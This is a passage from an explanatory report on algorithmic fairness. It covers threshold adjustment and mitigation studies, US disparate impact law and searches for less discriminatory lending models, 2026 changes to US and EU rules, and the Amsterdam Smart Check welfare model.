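None of these thresholds gives group B a true positive rate of 70% and a false positive rate of 20%. But the agency can flag everyone in group B above 0.7, nobody below 0.3, and a randomly chosen third of those in between. The true positive rate is then 60% plus a third of the 30 points between the two thresholds, or 70%, and the false positive rate is 10% plus a third of 30 points, or 20%. Equalized odds now holds exactly. To achieve this, the agency gave up the threshold of 0.5 for group B, which would have caught more undue claims with no more needless inspections, and group A gained nothing from the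 change.

Hardt and colleagues calculated what such rules would cost a lender, using 301,536 American credit scores from 2003 for people in four racial groups. They assumed a loan is profitable if the borrower has at least an 82% chance of not defaulting on any account.

| Rule | Share of the maximum profit |
|---|---|
| One threshold for everyone | 99.3% |
| Equal opportunity | 92.8% |
| Equalized odds | 80.2% |
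| Statistical parity | 69.8% |

Equalized odds is expensive for the lender because the scores predict default less accurately for minorities, and decisions about every group can be only as accurate as those about the group the scores predict worst. Hardt and colleagues see an advantage in this, because the lender now loses money when it predicts poorly for minorities and so has a reason to collect better information. They also recommend adjusting decisions only when better features and data are no longer an option.

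*Active Fairness in Algorithmic Decision Making* (2018) reports that people have found it discouraging to use randomness to reach equalized odds, and a claimant could understandably object to an inspection decided by a coin toss. Allowing a small gap between the groups' error rates can help, since each group can then stay closer to its own best threshold. Separate thresholds also require the agency to know each applicant's group when it decides, and discrimination law may forbid it to use that information.

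### Does a more complicated method do better?

Hundreds of papers have claimed to improve on adjusting thresholds. Cruz and Hardt (2023), in *Unprocessing Seven Years of Algorithmic Fairness*, argue that many of the comparisons were flawed. Researchers usually adjusted thresholds until the error rates were exactly equal but allowed the competing method a small gap, which makes high accuracy easier to achieve. The methods also started from models of different quality, so a new method could seem to balance fairness and accuracy better only because its underlying model was better.

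Cruz and Hardt dealt with the first problem by calculating the best thresholds for any permitted gap. For the second, they invented *unprocessing*, which means choosing the thresholds for each group that make a model as accurate as possible, ignoring fairness. They did this for every model, including those trained for fairness. This shows how good the scores behind a model's decisions are.

The researchers trained 11,000 models on 11 tasks from six datasets, most of them from an American census survey, to predict outcomes such as income, employment and health insurance. They combined four ordinary types of model with five fairness methods and tried each of the 20 combinations with 50 settings. For each task they picked the model with the highest accuracy after unprocessing and adjusted its thresholds to meet each permitted gap, in steps of one percentage point. On data the models had not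 seen, this adjusted model matched or beat all the others at every gap, within the margin of error.

In three of the five main census tasks, however, the most accurate scores came from a model trained with a fairness method. Cruz and Hardt suggest that these methods may benefit from using more computing time, since exponentiated gradient took about ten times as long as ordinary training.

The result is easier to trust because Hardt and colleagues had already proved that adjustment is nearly optimal when the scores are close to the best possible ones. Modern methods probably get that close on tabular data about people, but this is less certain for images and text, which the 2023 study did not cover. The study also measured only the gap in error rates, so it does not show that adjustment is best for statistical parity. In the 2018 tests by Agarwal and colleagues, adjustment removed every detectable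 disparity but sometimes caused more errors than their own method did at a similar level of disparity. The flaws that Cruz and Hardt describe may explain this, or the scores may have been further from the best possible.

A later test suggests that the finding may not extend to decisions with more than two options. Boubekraoui and colleagues compared their own method with one that adjusts a finished model's predictions among several classes. The adjustment method balanced fairness and predictive quality less well than the ordinary model did without mitigation. The researchers did not unprocess the models or allow every method the same gap, so their comparison is weaker than the one from 2023.

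### Who gains and who loses

A gap between two groups can shrink because the worse-off group gained, the better-off group lost, or both. *Levelling down* means closing a gap by making things worse for the better-off group without helping the other. Suppose a model detects 90% of illnesses in one group and 80% in another. If a mitigation method changes these figures to 78% and 77%, the gap falls from ten points to one, but more patients in both groups go undiagnosed.

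Earlier studies had found levelling down in software for images and language. Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Software Fairness Dilemma*, looked for it in tables of data about income, reoffending, credit, bank deposits and health care. They applied eight mitigation methods to 32 tasks and ran each of the 256 cases 20 times. A person counts as selected if the model predicts the favourable outcome for them, such as good credit. The share of people selected in the privileged group fell significantly in 52.0% of cases and rose in 7.4%. In the unprivileged group, it rose in 64.1% and fell in 3.1%.

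Chen and colleagues call this a zero-sum pattern, but they counted the changes in the two groups separately, so their figures do not show how often one group gained while the other lost. They did find that larger reductions in disparity were associated with larger losses for the privileged group and larger gains for the unprivileged one.

Their figures also show that selection rates can hide levelling down. The table gives the averages for the method that adjusts decisions to meet equalized odds, before and after:

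| | Privileged group | Unprivileged group |
|---|---|---|
| Selected | 48.9% → 46.5% | 34.8% → 39.2% |
| True positive rate | 70.4% → 66.0% | 60.5% → 63.1% |
| False positive rate | 33.4% → 32.3% | 22.9% → 28.7% |
| Difference between the two rates | 37.0 → 33.7 points | 37.6 → 34.4 points |

The gaps in both error rates shrank from about ten points to three or four, so the method did most of what it was supposed to do. The unprivileged group also received more favourable decisions. But the measure in the last row, how well the decisions distinguish people who qualify from people who do not, fell by about three points in both groups. Some of the added favourable decisions went to people who did not qualify. Chen and colleagues count these as a benefit to the group, which is reasonable if the decision is release from jail. It is doubtful for loans, because borrowers who default can end up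 with lower credit scores than if the bank had refused them.

Images and text may behave differently from tabular data because large models can fit their training data almost perfectly, and meet the fairness condition on it, but then fail to do the same on new cases. Chen and colleagues take this explanation from earlier work. The models trained on tabular data still made errors on 9% of their training data, and the effects on new data resembled those in training.

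Chen and colleagues also tried to avoid losses for the privileged group by applying a mitigation method only to the unprivileged one. The unprivileged group kept its gains, and accuracy was about the same as when they applied the method to everyone. But the gap in selection rates was significantly larger in 16 of the 32 tasks and smaller in only one. This approach also selects more people overall, by about one percentage point on average. A court can release more defendants, but a bank with money for 1,000 loans cannot give more to one group without giving fewer to another.

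### Other definitions and smaller groups

Improving a model on one definition can make it worse on another. On a well-known dataset about American incomes, Boubekraoui and colleagues trained a model for statistical parity between men and women. The gap in selection rates shrank, but the model did worse than an ordinary one on equal opportunity and on a measure that averages the gaps in both error rates. Likewise, in the welfare example, raising group B's flag rate to group A's level while catching the same undue claims more than doubles group B's false positive rate.

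Training for statistical parity and equalized odds together improved all three measures on all three datasets with two outcomes, though each measure generally improved less than when training targeted its definition alone. This is consistent with the theorem that a model can't satisfy both definitions at once when base rates differ, because a model that starts far from both can still move closer to both.

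Improving fairness under one definition need not worsen it under others. *FairRF* (d'Alosio, Hort and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that flips the recorded protected attribute in some training records and searches for the best share of flips and model settings. The search considers only statistical parity and accuracy, and returns a set of models that balance the two differently. In a comparison with 26 alternatives, the method improved equal opportunity and the average gap in error rates more consistently than other mitigation methods did. In the tests by Chen and colleagues, changes in all three fairness measures also tended to go together.

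None of these three measures shows how reliable a flag is. Penn and Patty point out that equal error rates and predictive parity still conflict after a randomised adjustment, as long as people's behaviour stays the same. A method can therefore do well on all three and still give inspectors flags that are less reliable for one group than for another.

Mitigation is also harder when groups are defined by two attributes. Suppose a lender closes the gap between men and women by approving more women, and most of the women just below the threshold are white. The gap between white and black applicants then grows. Chen and colleagues cite an earlier study in which reducing bias on one attribute increased it on others.

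In their own study they also gave seven methods both attributes at once, for example sex and race. Each task then had four groups, which they ranked by how often members had the favourable outcome in the training data. The table shows how many of 84 cases brought a significant change in the share selected:

| Group | Rose | Fell |
|---|---|---|
| Most favoured | 15 | 41 |
| Second | 23 | 25 |
| Third | 38 | 12 |
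| Least favoured | 57 | 4 |

The least favoured group usually gained. The second group was about as likely to gain as not, so someone who belongs to one privileged and one unprivileged group cannot easily predict what mitigation will do for them.

More groups also mean larger gaps to close. In Cruz and Hardt's study, the most accurate income model had a gap in error rates of 16 points between white and black people, and 38 points across four racial groups. Finer groups contain fewer people, so sampling error grows along with the number of conditions to meet.

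### When the population changes

In all these tests, the researchers split each dataset at random, trained on one part and tested on another, so the people in the test resembled the people in training. But a benefits agency trains its model on last year's applicants and uses it to make decisions about next year's, who may differ.

Hardt and colleagues calculate their thresholds from the joint distribution of score, group and outcome, meaning how often each combination of the three occurs. If that distribution changes, the old thresholds may no longer equalise error rates. Suppose a model flags 5% of proper claims from people with regular incomes and 35% from people with irregular ones, and each type of income accounts for half of the proper claims in both groups. The false positive rate is then 20% in both groups. Later, a delivery company hires mostly from group B, and the share of that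 group's proper claims that come from people with irregular incomes rises to 80%. With the same model and thresholds, group B's false positive rate rises to 0.2 × 5% + 0.8 × 35% = 29%, while group A's stays at 20%.

Which definition fails depends on what changes. If undue claims become more common in one group, but undue and proper claims look the same as before, equalized odds still holds but statistical parity fails, because the model now flags more people in that group. In the delivery company example, by contrast, a score could remain calibrated while the groups' error rates diverged, provided that each kind of applicant stayed as risky as before.

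Reweighting and constrained training may both fail to meet their fairness definition if the population changes after training. Reweighting takes its weights from counts in the old data, and the guarantee for exponentiated gradient covers only the population that supplied the training data. A model can cause such a change if applicants learn what triggers an inspection and behave differently. However, Cruz and Hardt mention work suggesting that fairness constraints can sometimes make a model more robust to these shifts.

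An agency that adjusts decisions can recalculate its thresholds without retraining the model. But it needs recent outcomes for every group, including people the model did not flag, so it would have to inspect a random sample of applications for as long as it uses the model.

### What developers and researchers use

In *Applications and Challenges of Fairness APIs in Machine Learning Software*, Das, Uddin and colleagues (2025) searched GitHub, a website where programmers share code, for projects that used any of 13 free software libraries for measuring or reducing bias. Of 1,885 candidates, 204 really used one. Some were learning exercises, and others dealt with real problems in law, business and health care. Developers mostly measured disparities between groups and gave less attention to individual fairness or to subgroups. To reduce a disparity, they most often changed how the model was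 trained, usually by adding fairness constraints.

This goes against the results of the 2023 comparison, but developers can have good reasons for it, such as not knowing people's groups when the model makes decisions. The 204 projects are also public, and companies may work differently on private code. Das and colleagues read 4,212 posts in which users and developers of the libraries discussed problems. Besides bugs and installation trouble, users struggled to work out what fairness means in a given context, which a library cannot determine for them.

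Research papers concentrate on a narrow set of problems. In *How is fairness measured in practice?*, Putman, Lewis and Rudoler analysed 312 articles, published between 2015 and March 2025, that assessed fairness on real data. Of these, 90.1% studied decisions with two possible outcomes, and 88.1% compared one algorithm with another. Only eight compared an algorithm with human decisions, so this literature gives little help to an agency that is considering replacing its officials' judgement with a model and needs to know which would be fairer.

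Putman and colleagues also criticise researchers for rarely including the people affected. They describe a worry about *fairness washing*, where a developer tests many metrics and reports only those on which the model does well. Mitigation makes this easier, because a method nearly always improves the metric it optimises. With the income data, a developer could truthfully report a smaller gap in selection rates between men and women and leave out that the gaps in error rates had grown.

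## What does discrimination law demand, and can a less discriminatory model be found?

Discrimination law forbids some of the ways developers can narrow a gap between groups, but a company can also be liable for leaving the gap as it is. American courts have developed both rules over half a century, mostly in cases about jobs, housing and credit.

### Two doctrines and three steps

*Disparate treatment* means treating people differently because of a protected attribute. A bank does this if it charges women more for the same loan, or if it picks a seemingly neutral rule to keep women out. *Disparate impact* means that a neutral practice burdens one group more than others without adequate justification, even if no one intended it to. The Supreme Court recognised this kind of discrimination in 1971 in *Griggs v. Duke Power*, a case about an employer's job requirements. *What Constitutes a Less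 Discriminatory Algorithm?* (Laufer, Raghavan and Barocas, 2024) explains that disparate impact matters most for algorithms because developers rarely intend to discriminate and often leave protected attributes out of their models, so a claim of disparate treatment would usually fail.

*The Legal Duty to Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (Black, Koepke and colleagues, 2024) describes the three steps of a disparate impact case. Suppose a lender denies a woman a loan and she sues. She must first show that the lender's model approves women less often than men. The lender can then defend the model by showing that it serves a legitimate business need, such as predicting default. Even if the lender succeeds, she can win by presenting a *less discriminatory alternative*, a different practice or model that serves the same need with a smaller disparity.

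How large must a disparity be to count at the first step? For employment, federal agencies adopted a rule of thumb in guidelines from 1978. The *four-fifths rule* compares selection rates:

impact ratio = selection rate of the group / highest selection rate of any group

A ratio of selection rates below 0.8 counts as evidence of disparate impact. If an employer interviews 60 of 200 male applicants and 33 of 150 female applicants, the rates are 30% and 22%, and the ratio of the women's rate to the men's is 0.73. Three more interviews for women would have raised it to 0.8.

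The rule is a loose version of statistical parity, and it ignores sample size. In this example, chance alone would produce a gap at least this large about one time in eleven. A company that hires 60% of 10,000 men and 50% of 10,000 women passes with a ratio of 0.83, although chance could not plausibly explain the gap. The rule is also lenient when the harm is rare. If a fraud model flags 5% of one group and 12% of another, the shares not flagged are 95% and 88%, and the ratio is 0.93. Courts therefore also look at statistical significance, and passing the rule does not guarantee that a company is legally safe.

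### When one doctrine forbids what the other seems to invite

A lender that fears a disparate impact claim could set a separate score threshold for each group, as in the adjustment methods described earlier. Suppose it approves white applicants with scores above 0.75 and black applicants with scores above 0.65. The gap in approvals shrinks, but the lender now approves a black applicant with a score of 0.70 and refuses a white applicant with the same score because of race, which is disparate treatment.

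The Supreme Court dealt with a similar conflict in 2009, after the city of New Haven threw out the results of a promotion exam for firefighters because white candidates had done much better than black ones. The Court held that an employer may do this only if it has strong evidence that keeping the results would make it liable for disparate impact. In 2023, in a case against Harvard, the Court struck down the use of race in college admissions.

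Black and colleagues argue that companies can still compare finished models and pick the one with the smaller disparity. The Harvard case concerned a constitutional clause that does not apply directly to private companies, and the Court objected to race tipping the decision about an individual applicant. A developer who compares two models' total approval rates is not deciding about any individual. But Black and colleagues say that training a model to equalise selection rates may raise legal concerns.

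These two methods can produce similar models. A developer who trains a thousand models and keeps the one that approves the most black applicants may end up with much the same model as a developer who made equal approval rates a condition of training. The legal difference lies in how the developer arrived at the model, and courts have not yet settled how much that matters.

### Many models, equally accurate

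The third step of a disparate impact case depends on whether a less discriminatory alternative exists. Computer scientists have found that a prediction problem usually has many models with practically the same accuracy that make mistakes about different people, which they call *model multiplicity*. Changing a model for fairness therefore doesn't necessarily reduce accuracy, though many people assume it must because they think each problem has a single best model.

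Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply for loans, and 60 in each group would repay. A lender has two models to choose from (the figures are invented):

| | Model 1: men | Model 1: women | Model 2: men | Model 2: women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good borrowers approved | 55 | 45 | 50 | 50 |
| Bad borrowers approved | 15 | 5 | 10 | 10 |
| Total approved | 70 | 50 | 60 | 60 |
| Mistakes | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 |

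Each model classifies 80% of applicants correctly and gives the lender 100 good loans and 20 bad ones. But the first has an impact ratio of 0.71, and the second has a ratio of 1. If all the loans are the same size, the lender has no business reason to prefer the first.

There is less room for this when a model makes few mistakes, since there are fewer to redistribute. Laufer and colleagues calculated where the room runs out. They measure a model's *utility* to the company as U = TPR − λ × FPR, where λ is the weight of false positives. Let group 1 have the higher base rate. An equally useful model with no gap in selection rates exists as long as the current model's utility is no higher than

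U* = 1 − min(n₁/n₊, λn₂/n₋) × (b₁ − b₂)

Here n₁ and n₂ are the sizes of the groups, b₁ and b₂ are their base rates, and n₊ and n₋ are the numbers of people who do and do not have the outcome. Suppose 80 of 100 applicants in one group and 60 of 100 in the other would repay, and λ is 1. Then U* is 1 − (100/140) × 0.2, or about 0.86. A perfect model has a utility of 1 and a 20-point gap in approval rates. The way to close that gap that loses the least utility is to turn away 20 good borrowers from the first group, which lowers the true positive rate to 120/140, or 86%. A lender whose model approves 85% of good borrowers and 40% of bad ones has a utility of 0.45, so it cannot argue that its gap is mathematically unavoidable.

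These better decisions, like the fair selections that Bell and colleagues found, may be out of reach for a model that has to predict the outcomes. Laufer and colleagues also proved that checking whether any less discriminatory alternative exists is *NP-complete*, which means no known method can do it quickly in every case. However, with full information, a company can efficiently get as close as it likes to the smallest possible disparity. If the law ignored trivial improvements, the difficulty of finding the best model would be a poor reason not to search.

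### Who should have to look?

Under the usual three steps, finding a less discriminatory alternative is the plaintiff's job. Black and colleagues think this makes little sense for algorithms. A rejected applicant rarely has the data, money or expertise to build a rival credit model. The lender has all three, and it already compares many versions of its model to find the most accurate. Comparing their approval rates too would take little extra work. They also argue that a company can hardly call a model necessary if a reasonable search would have found an equally accurate one with a smaller disparity. They conclude that the company should have to prove, at the second step, that it searched before using the model.

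There is some precedent for this. After *Griggs*, several appeals courts required employers to show that no acceptable alternative existed. In 1975 the Supreme Court described alternatives as something the plaintiff could present, and in 1989 it made this harder for plaintiffs. Congress responded in 1991 by restoring the law on alternatives as it stood on June 4, 1989, the day before that ruling. But that law was also unclear, and courts still disagree about whether an alternative must be equally effective or only comparably effective, and about how much it may cost.

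Under the proposed duty, a company would need data or estimates of applicants' protected attributes. It would have to test regularly for disparities, search for less discriminatory models, set a procedure for deciding when to adopt one, and record why it stopped searching. How much effort is reasonable would depend on the company's resources, its competitors' practices and the size of the disparity. Black and colleagues add that the availability of a less discriminatory model does not justify using an algorithm that should not be used at all.

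The duty to search for a less discriminatory model would not fix a bad label. If a model predicts health care costs instead of need, a search among equally accurate models only compares different ways of predicting costs. Laufer and colleagues deliberately set this problem aside, though they note that a plaintiff could also challenge the label.

### How can a court tell that an alternative is better?

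Developers normally judge a model on *held-out data*, records they did not use to build it. Otherwise a model could do well by memorising the answers. Laufer and colleagues point out that this safeguard is missing in court, because the plaintiff can design an alternative model after seeing all the data on which the court will judge it.

They illustrate the problem with an absurd rule. A plaintiff has the lender's old records, which show who repaid, and a list of everyone who has applied since. The plaintiff proposes a "model" that approves only the people in the old records who repaid, plus everyone on the new list. It is perfectly accurate on the old data and has no disparity on the new data. No court would accept it, but a sufficiently flexible neural network can also memorise its data, and no sharp boundary separates such a network from this rule.

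A court could try to create held-out data by withholding the next few months of applications from both parties. This would let it compare approval rates but not accuracy, because repayment can take years to observe and the problem of selective labels remains.

Laufer and colleagues conclude that no purely numerical definition of a less discriminatory alternative can work. A court has to project how a model would perform on future applicants and judge whether that projection is reasonable. This is fairly easy when comparing two models of the same type, such as two small decision trees. It is much harder when a lender uses a simple formula and a plaintiff proposes a complex network, because complex models are more likely to have fit chance patterns in their training data.

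The court also has to decide which data to use. Suppose a lender tests two models, finds them equally good and deploys one at random. A year later, data on actual applicants show that the other would have had a smaller disparity. Laufer and colleagues think the earlier data are the fairer basis for deciding whether the lender did something wrong, since it could not have known about the later result. But a court would want all the data to decide which model the lender should use from now on, so one definition of a less discriminatory model cannot easily serve both purposes.

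This matters for the proposed duty. Black and colleagues suggest that a model the company found and rejected might count as evidence against the company. In experiments by Laufer and colleagues, however, an honest search among 100 models often rejected the one that turned out to have the smallest disparity on new data. For one type of model, the search picked that one only 37% of the time. Companies that expect their rejected models to be used against them in court may also search less. It would be fairer to judge a company by the test results it had when it made its choice.

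### Searches in lending

The best-known search for a less discriminatory model at a real lender involved Upstart, which uses machine learning to decide on loans. Upstart voluntarily let an independent monitor examine its model, and the monitor found significantly lower approval rates for black applicants than for white ones. The monitor then tried other combinations of features and settings and found several models with smaller disparities. Their performance was within the margin of uncertainty of Upstart's own measure.

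Upstart replied that the monitor's approach "would unacceptably compromise the accuracy of its models" and declined to adopt it. The process took most of two years, and Upstart changed its model before the monitor could recommend an alternative. Black and colleagues see this as proof that searching works and that companies should do it themselves. But the disagreement about accuracy is serious. Suppose a lender expects 5.0% of its loans to default, give or take 0.3 percentage points, and an alternative model has an expected rate of 5.2%. The difference is not statistically significant, but on a billion dollars of loans the best estimate is $2 million in extra losses if the lender recovers nothing after a default. Someone has to decide whether a model with that expected loss is "equally effective".

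Laufer and colleagues tested a very simple search on two public datasets, one about American incomes and one about German credit. They retrained a model on random samples of its training data, chose the version with the smallest gap in selection rates among 100, and measured it on new data. The table compares it with the average version, in percentage points:

| | Change in gap | Change in utility |
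|---|---|---|
| Incomes, decision tree | −4.5 | −1.1 |
| Incomes, logistic regression | −1.7 | −1.9 |
| Incomes, random forest | −1.0 | +1.2 |
| German credit, decision tree | −0.2 | −0.1 |
| German credit, logistic regression | −1.4 | −0.6 |
| German credit, random forest | −0.6 | +0.3 |

All three reductions in the gap on the income data were statistically significant. The random forest, which combines many decision trees, also became more useful, while logistic regression, a simple weighted formula, became less useful. None of the changes on the German data was significant, partly because the dataset and the initial gap were both small. Retraining at random takes little compute, but it produces only models that closely resemble the original.

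Samad, Akinwumi and colleagues (2025), in *Selecting for Less Discriminatory Algorithms*, searched more widely by comparing different types of model on American mortgage applications from 2021. These are some of the gaps between white and black applicants, in percentage points:

| | True positive rate | False positive rate | Predictive parity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 6 | 10 | 18 |
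| Nearest neighbours | 5 | 4 | 19 |
| Decision tree | 11 | 17 | 14 |
| Naive Bayes | 14 | 5 | 18 |
| Random forest | 24 | 43 | 3 |

The random forest was the most accurate, with a median just above 67%, but had by far the largest gaps in error rates. Replacing it with nearest neighbours, which copies the decisions on the most similar past applications, would cut those gaps to 5 points or less but lose some accuracy. It would also widen the gap in predictive parity from 3 points to 19, as expected given the conflict between the definitions.

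There are two reasons to treat these figures with caution. The paper defines its measure of equalized odds as the average of the gaps in true and false positive rates. For the random forest, that average would be 33.5 points, but the paper reports 24. More importantly, the models predicted whether the lender had approved the application, because the data do not show who repaid. Samad and colleagues assume that every refused applicant would have defaulted. If lenders refused some creditworthy black applicants, the approval label is biased, and a loss of accuracy is a poor measure of the cost to a lender.

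The study also shows how the two doctrines can conflict. For several types of model, adding race as a feature lowered the share of black applicants refused. But a lender that did this would be using race to decide individual applications.

Samad and colleagues mention an earlier project in which they trained mortgage models with a more elaborate method. The method reduced racial disparities in approvals by 13% without loss of accuracy, and lowered borrowing costs for black and Hispanic applicants by 20%. A 13% reduction would, for example, shrink a gap of 20 points to about 17. Searches can evidently find better models, but the improvements so far are mostly modest.

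### The 2026 change in American credit law

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act of 1974 forbids lenders to discriminate on the basis of race, sex, age and several other attributes. From 1977 its main regulation, Regulation B, recognised disparate impact under the name "effects test". Officials at the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), which now administers the regulation, had described rigorous searches for less discriminatory alternatives as a critical part of complying with fair lending law. But on April 22, 2026, the bureau issued a rule that removes the effects test and states that the act does not allow disparate impact claims. The rule has been in effect since July 21.

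The bureau's main reason is the wording of the act. CFPB's *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026) notes that other laws under which the Supreme Court has accepted such claims refer to a practice's effects, and that the credit act does not. According to KPMG (2026), the bureau reads "on the basis of" as not referring to effects. The rule also follows an April 2025 executive order telling agencies to eliminate disparate impact liability as far as possible. Bloomberg Government's *US Fair Lending Enforcement Curbed Under Trump CFPB's Final Rule* (2026) reports that the bureau's acting director, Russell Vought, presented the rule as part of a campaign against race-based policies.

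Opponents reply that regulators of both parties read the act differently for almost fifty years. *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections in Regulation B*, from the consumer law organisation NCLC, cites a 1976 Senate report that named *Griggs* as a guide to applying the act. The bureau acknowledges this report but gives priority to the act's own text. Critics also warn that claims will now need evidence of intent, such as emails, which is hard to find when a model makes the decision. The bureau adopted the rule as proposed, although most of the roughly 64,500 comments it received were opposed, according to Husch Blackwell.

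Two groups of plaintiffs have challenged the rule in court. The National Fair Housing Alliance and others sued in Washington on May 27, 2026, but did not ask the judge to suspend the rule. Consumer Finance Monitor reports that the two sides will exchange written arguments until January 12, 2027, and expects the case to reach the Supreme Court, whose conservative majority may well agree with the bureau. The National Urban League and an association of Massachusetts community developers filed a second case on October 29, which Rouzer (2026) announced in *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*.

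Disparate impact remains part of other laws:

| Area | Basis for disparate impact claims |
|---|---|
| Employment | Title VII of the Civil Rights Act, confirmed by Congress in 1991 |
| Age discrimination at work | Age Discrimination in Employment Act, under a 2005 Supreme Court decision |
| Housing and mortgages | Fair Housing Act, under a 2015 Supreme Court decision |
| Car loans, credit cards and other credit | Laws of some states |

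The federal housing department proposed in January 2026 to repeal its disparate impact regulation, but this would not overturn the 2015 decision. NCLC names California, Illinois, Massachusetts, New Jersey and New York as states with strong discrimination laws, and Maryland added protection against discriminatory effects to its housing law in May 2026. Borrowers can still argue in court that the bureau has misread the credit act. In practice, the largest gap in protection is for loans not secured on a home in states whose law does not cover disparate impact.

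The new rule may also make lenders more nervous about searching for alternatives. It still forbids neutral criteria that serve as proxies for a protected attribute if a lender designed or applied them "with the intention of advantaging or disadvantaging" people. A lender that drops a feature to approve more black applicants might worry that someone will accuse it of that intention. Black and colleagues would answer that choosing between neutral models is not a preference for anyone, but they wrote before the rule.

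### Colorado: from prevention to disclosure

In 2024 Colorado became the first American state to pass a broad law on AI in important decisions, such as those about jobs, loans and health care. The law gave developers and the organisations that use their systems a duty of care to prevent algorithmic discrimination. It also required those organisations to assess the systems' impact. On May 14, 2026, before the duty of care had taken effect, the governor signed a replacement law that drops it.

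From January 1, 2027, companies must instead tell people when an automated system materially influences such a decision. After an unfavourable decision, they have 30 days to explain it and the system's role in it. People can correct wrong data and ask for a human to reconsider, where this is commercially reasonable. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute Focused on Transparency* reports that critics had found the old law too complex and burdensome, a concern the governor shared when he signed it. Elon Musk's company xAI had also sued to block the old law, arguing that it violated free speech and equal protection, and the Justice Department moved to join the suit. The state had agreed not to enforce the old law or any replacement until the court ruled on xAI's request for an injunction.

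The privacy organisation EPIC objects in *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law* (2026) that the legislature removed important safeguards, exempted many industries and gave individuals no right to sue under the new law. Disclosure may help a rejected applicant discover that the lender has the wrong income on file, but one person's explanation cannot reveal that the model rejects women more often, or that an equally accurate model would not. Colorado's ordinary discrimination laws still apply to automated decisions. The new disclosure duties do not cover some fraud-prevention uses, so they might not apply to a model that flags suspicious benefit claims.

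### Sensitive data in the European Union

European law also distinguishes direct discrimination from indirect discrimination, which resembles disparate impact and requires no intent. But European data protection law generally forbids developers to process data on ethnic origin, religion, health or sexual orientation without a specific justification, so they may be unable to measure a disparity. This restriction does not cover sex or age. In the United States, Regulation B similarly limits what lenders may ask applicants about protected attributes.

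The EU's AI Act of 2024 makes an exception for *high-risk* systems, which include many used for hiring, credit and public benefits. Their providers may process sensitive data if this is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias, and if other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be enough. They must restrict access to the sensitive data, keep them from third parties, and delete them once they have corrected the bias. The exception lets a provider check whether its model works worse for an ethnic minority, but it does not let a lender apply different standards to applicants of different origins.

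In November 2025 the European Commission proposed to extend this permission to other AI systems and to organisations that only use them. The proposal was part of the Digital Omnibus, a package that amends the AI Act. The amendment took effect on July 27, 2026, the *National Law Review* reported that month. It postponed the duties for high-risk systems, including providers' duty to examine training data for bias, to December 2027 and August 2028.

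## Did carefully mitigated systems treat groups more equally in use?

A developer can choose a fairness definition, repair the label, narrow the gap on stored data and satisfy the law without knowing how the system will treat new people. Finding out requires records of the system in use, which organisations rarely share. The city of Amsterdam and the American hiring company pymetrics worked hard on fairness beforehand and did share such records. Their systems passed the organisations' own tests, but outsiders or the developers later found disparities in use. Disparities did fall in some other systems, though not always because of a mitigation method.

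### Amsterdam's Smart Check

When someone applies for welfare in Amsterdam, a caseworker reads the application and can pass it to investigators, who may demand bank records, summon the applicant or visit their home. More than half of these investigations find no wrongdoing, according to Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025). In 2019 the city began designing Smart Check, a model to screen applications in place of caseworkers. The city hoped Smart Check would send investigators fewer applications, with errors in a larger share of them, and be less biased than the caseworkers.

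The city's data scientists trained the model on 3,400 past investigations. The label recorded whether the application had been "investigation-worthy", a term the city admitted was open to interpretation. The 15 features included the applicant's assets, any earlier benefits and the number of addresses on file. The developers left out sex, nationality and age, and tried to avoid proxies such as postal codes. They chose a type of model that adds up a separate contribution from each feature, so staff could see what had raised a score. Applications that scored above 0.56 would go to investigators.

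The city also consulted a council of 15 benefit recipients, advocates and other representatives. The council persuaded the city to drop age and several other features, but then asked it to abandon the experiment. The council wrote in March 2022 that running everyone through an algorithm was disproportionate because only about 3% of applications were fraudulent, but the city went ahead.

### Four ways to count the same mistakes

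After a public records request, the city gave journalists its code and ran their tests on data that privacy law prevented it from handing over. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* gives these results for the first version of the model:

| | Dutch nationals | Other nationals |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged, as a share of the group | 34.6% | 53.0% |
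| Wrongly flagged, as a share of those flagged | 39.6% | 33.3% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of the group | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of those who did not need investigating | 25.9% | 43.9% |

The first row tests statistical parity, the second predictive parity, and the last equal false positive rates. Three rows show a bias against foreigners, but the second shows a bias against Dutch nationals, because flags on them were wrong more often.

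The city decided to equalise the *false positive share* (third row). An investigation is a burden on someone who has done nothing wrong, and the city wanted each group to carry the same amount of that burden. It rejected the measure in the second row because it thought this reflected the model's efficiency more than the effect on vulnerable groups.

The false positive share also has a practical advantage over the false positive rate, because it requires no information about the people the model did not flag.

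But equal false positive shares do not give honest applicants in both groups the same risk of being wrongly flagged. The figures in the table imply that 47% of the Dutch applications and 60% of the others deserved investigation. If the model had wrongly flagged 15% of each group's applications, the false positive rate would have been about 28% for Dutch nationals and 37% for foreigners, because the rate counts only applications that did not deserve investigation, and these made up a smaller share of the foreigners' applications.

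### From the first test to the pilot

In 2022 the city ran the model on applications from the previous year. Investigators rechecked the flagged applications, without consequences for the applicants. By the city's chosen measure, the model was about 30% more likely to wrongly flag foreigners than Dutch nationals, almost twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality as those with a Western one, and 14% more likely to wrongly flag men than women. The city also examined its caseworkers' decisions, which few agencies do before introducing a model. Caseworkers wrongly flagged women more often than men, and Dutch nationals more often than foreigners.

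The developers then reweighted the training data, correcting only for nationality. They gave less weight to non-Western applicants who had deserved investigation and more to Western applicants who had deserved it. On the stored applications, the false positive shares of the two groups became almost equal. In the city's tests, the model was also 20% more accurate than the caseworkers.

Other gaps remained or grew. The model still wrongly flagged men more often than women. The gap between Dutch and foreign applicants in the share of flags that were wrong grew substantially, as did the gap in false positive rates between full-time parents and everyone else. The city had not looked at parenthood. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city informally, had warned that reweighting by nationality would not guarantee fairness to smaller groups, such as women with a migration background.

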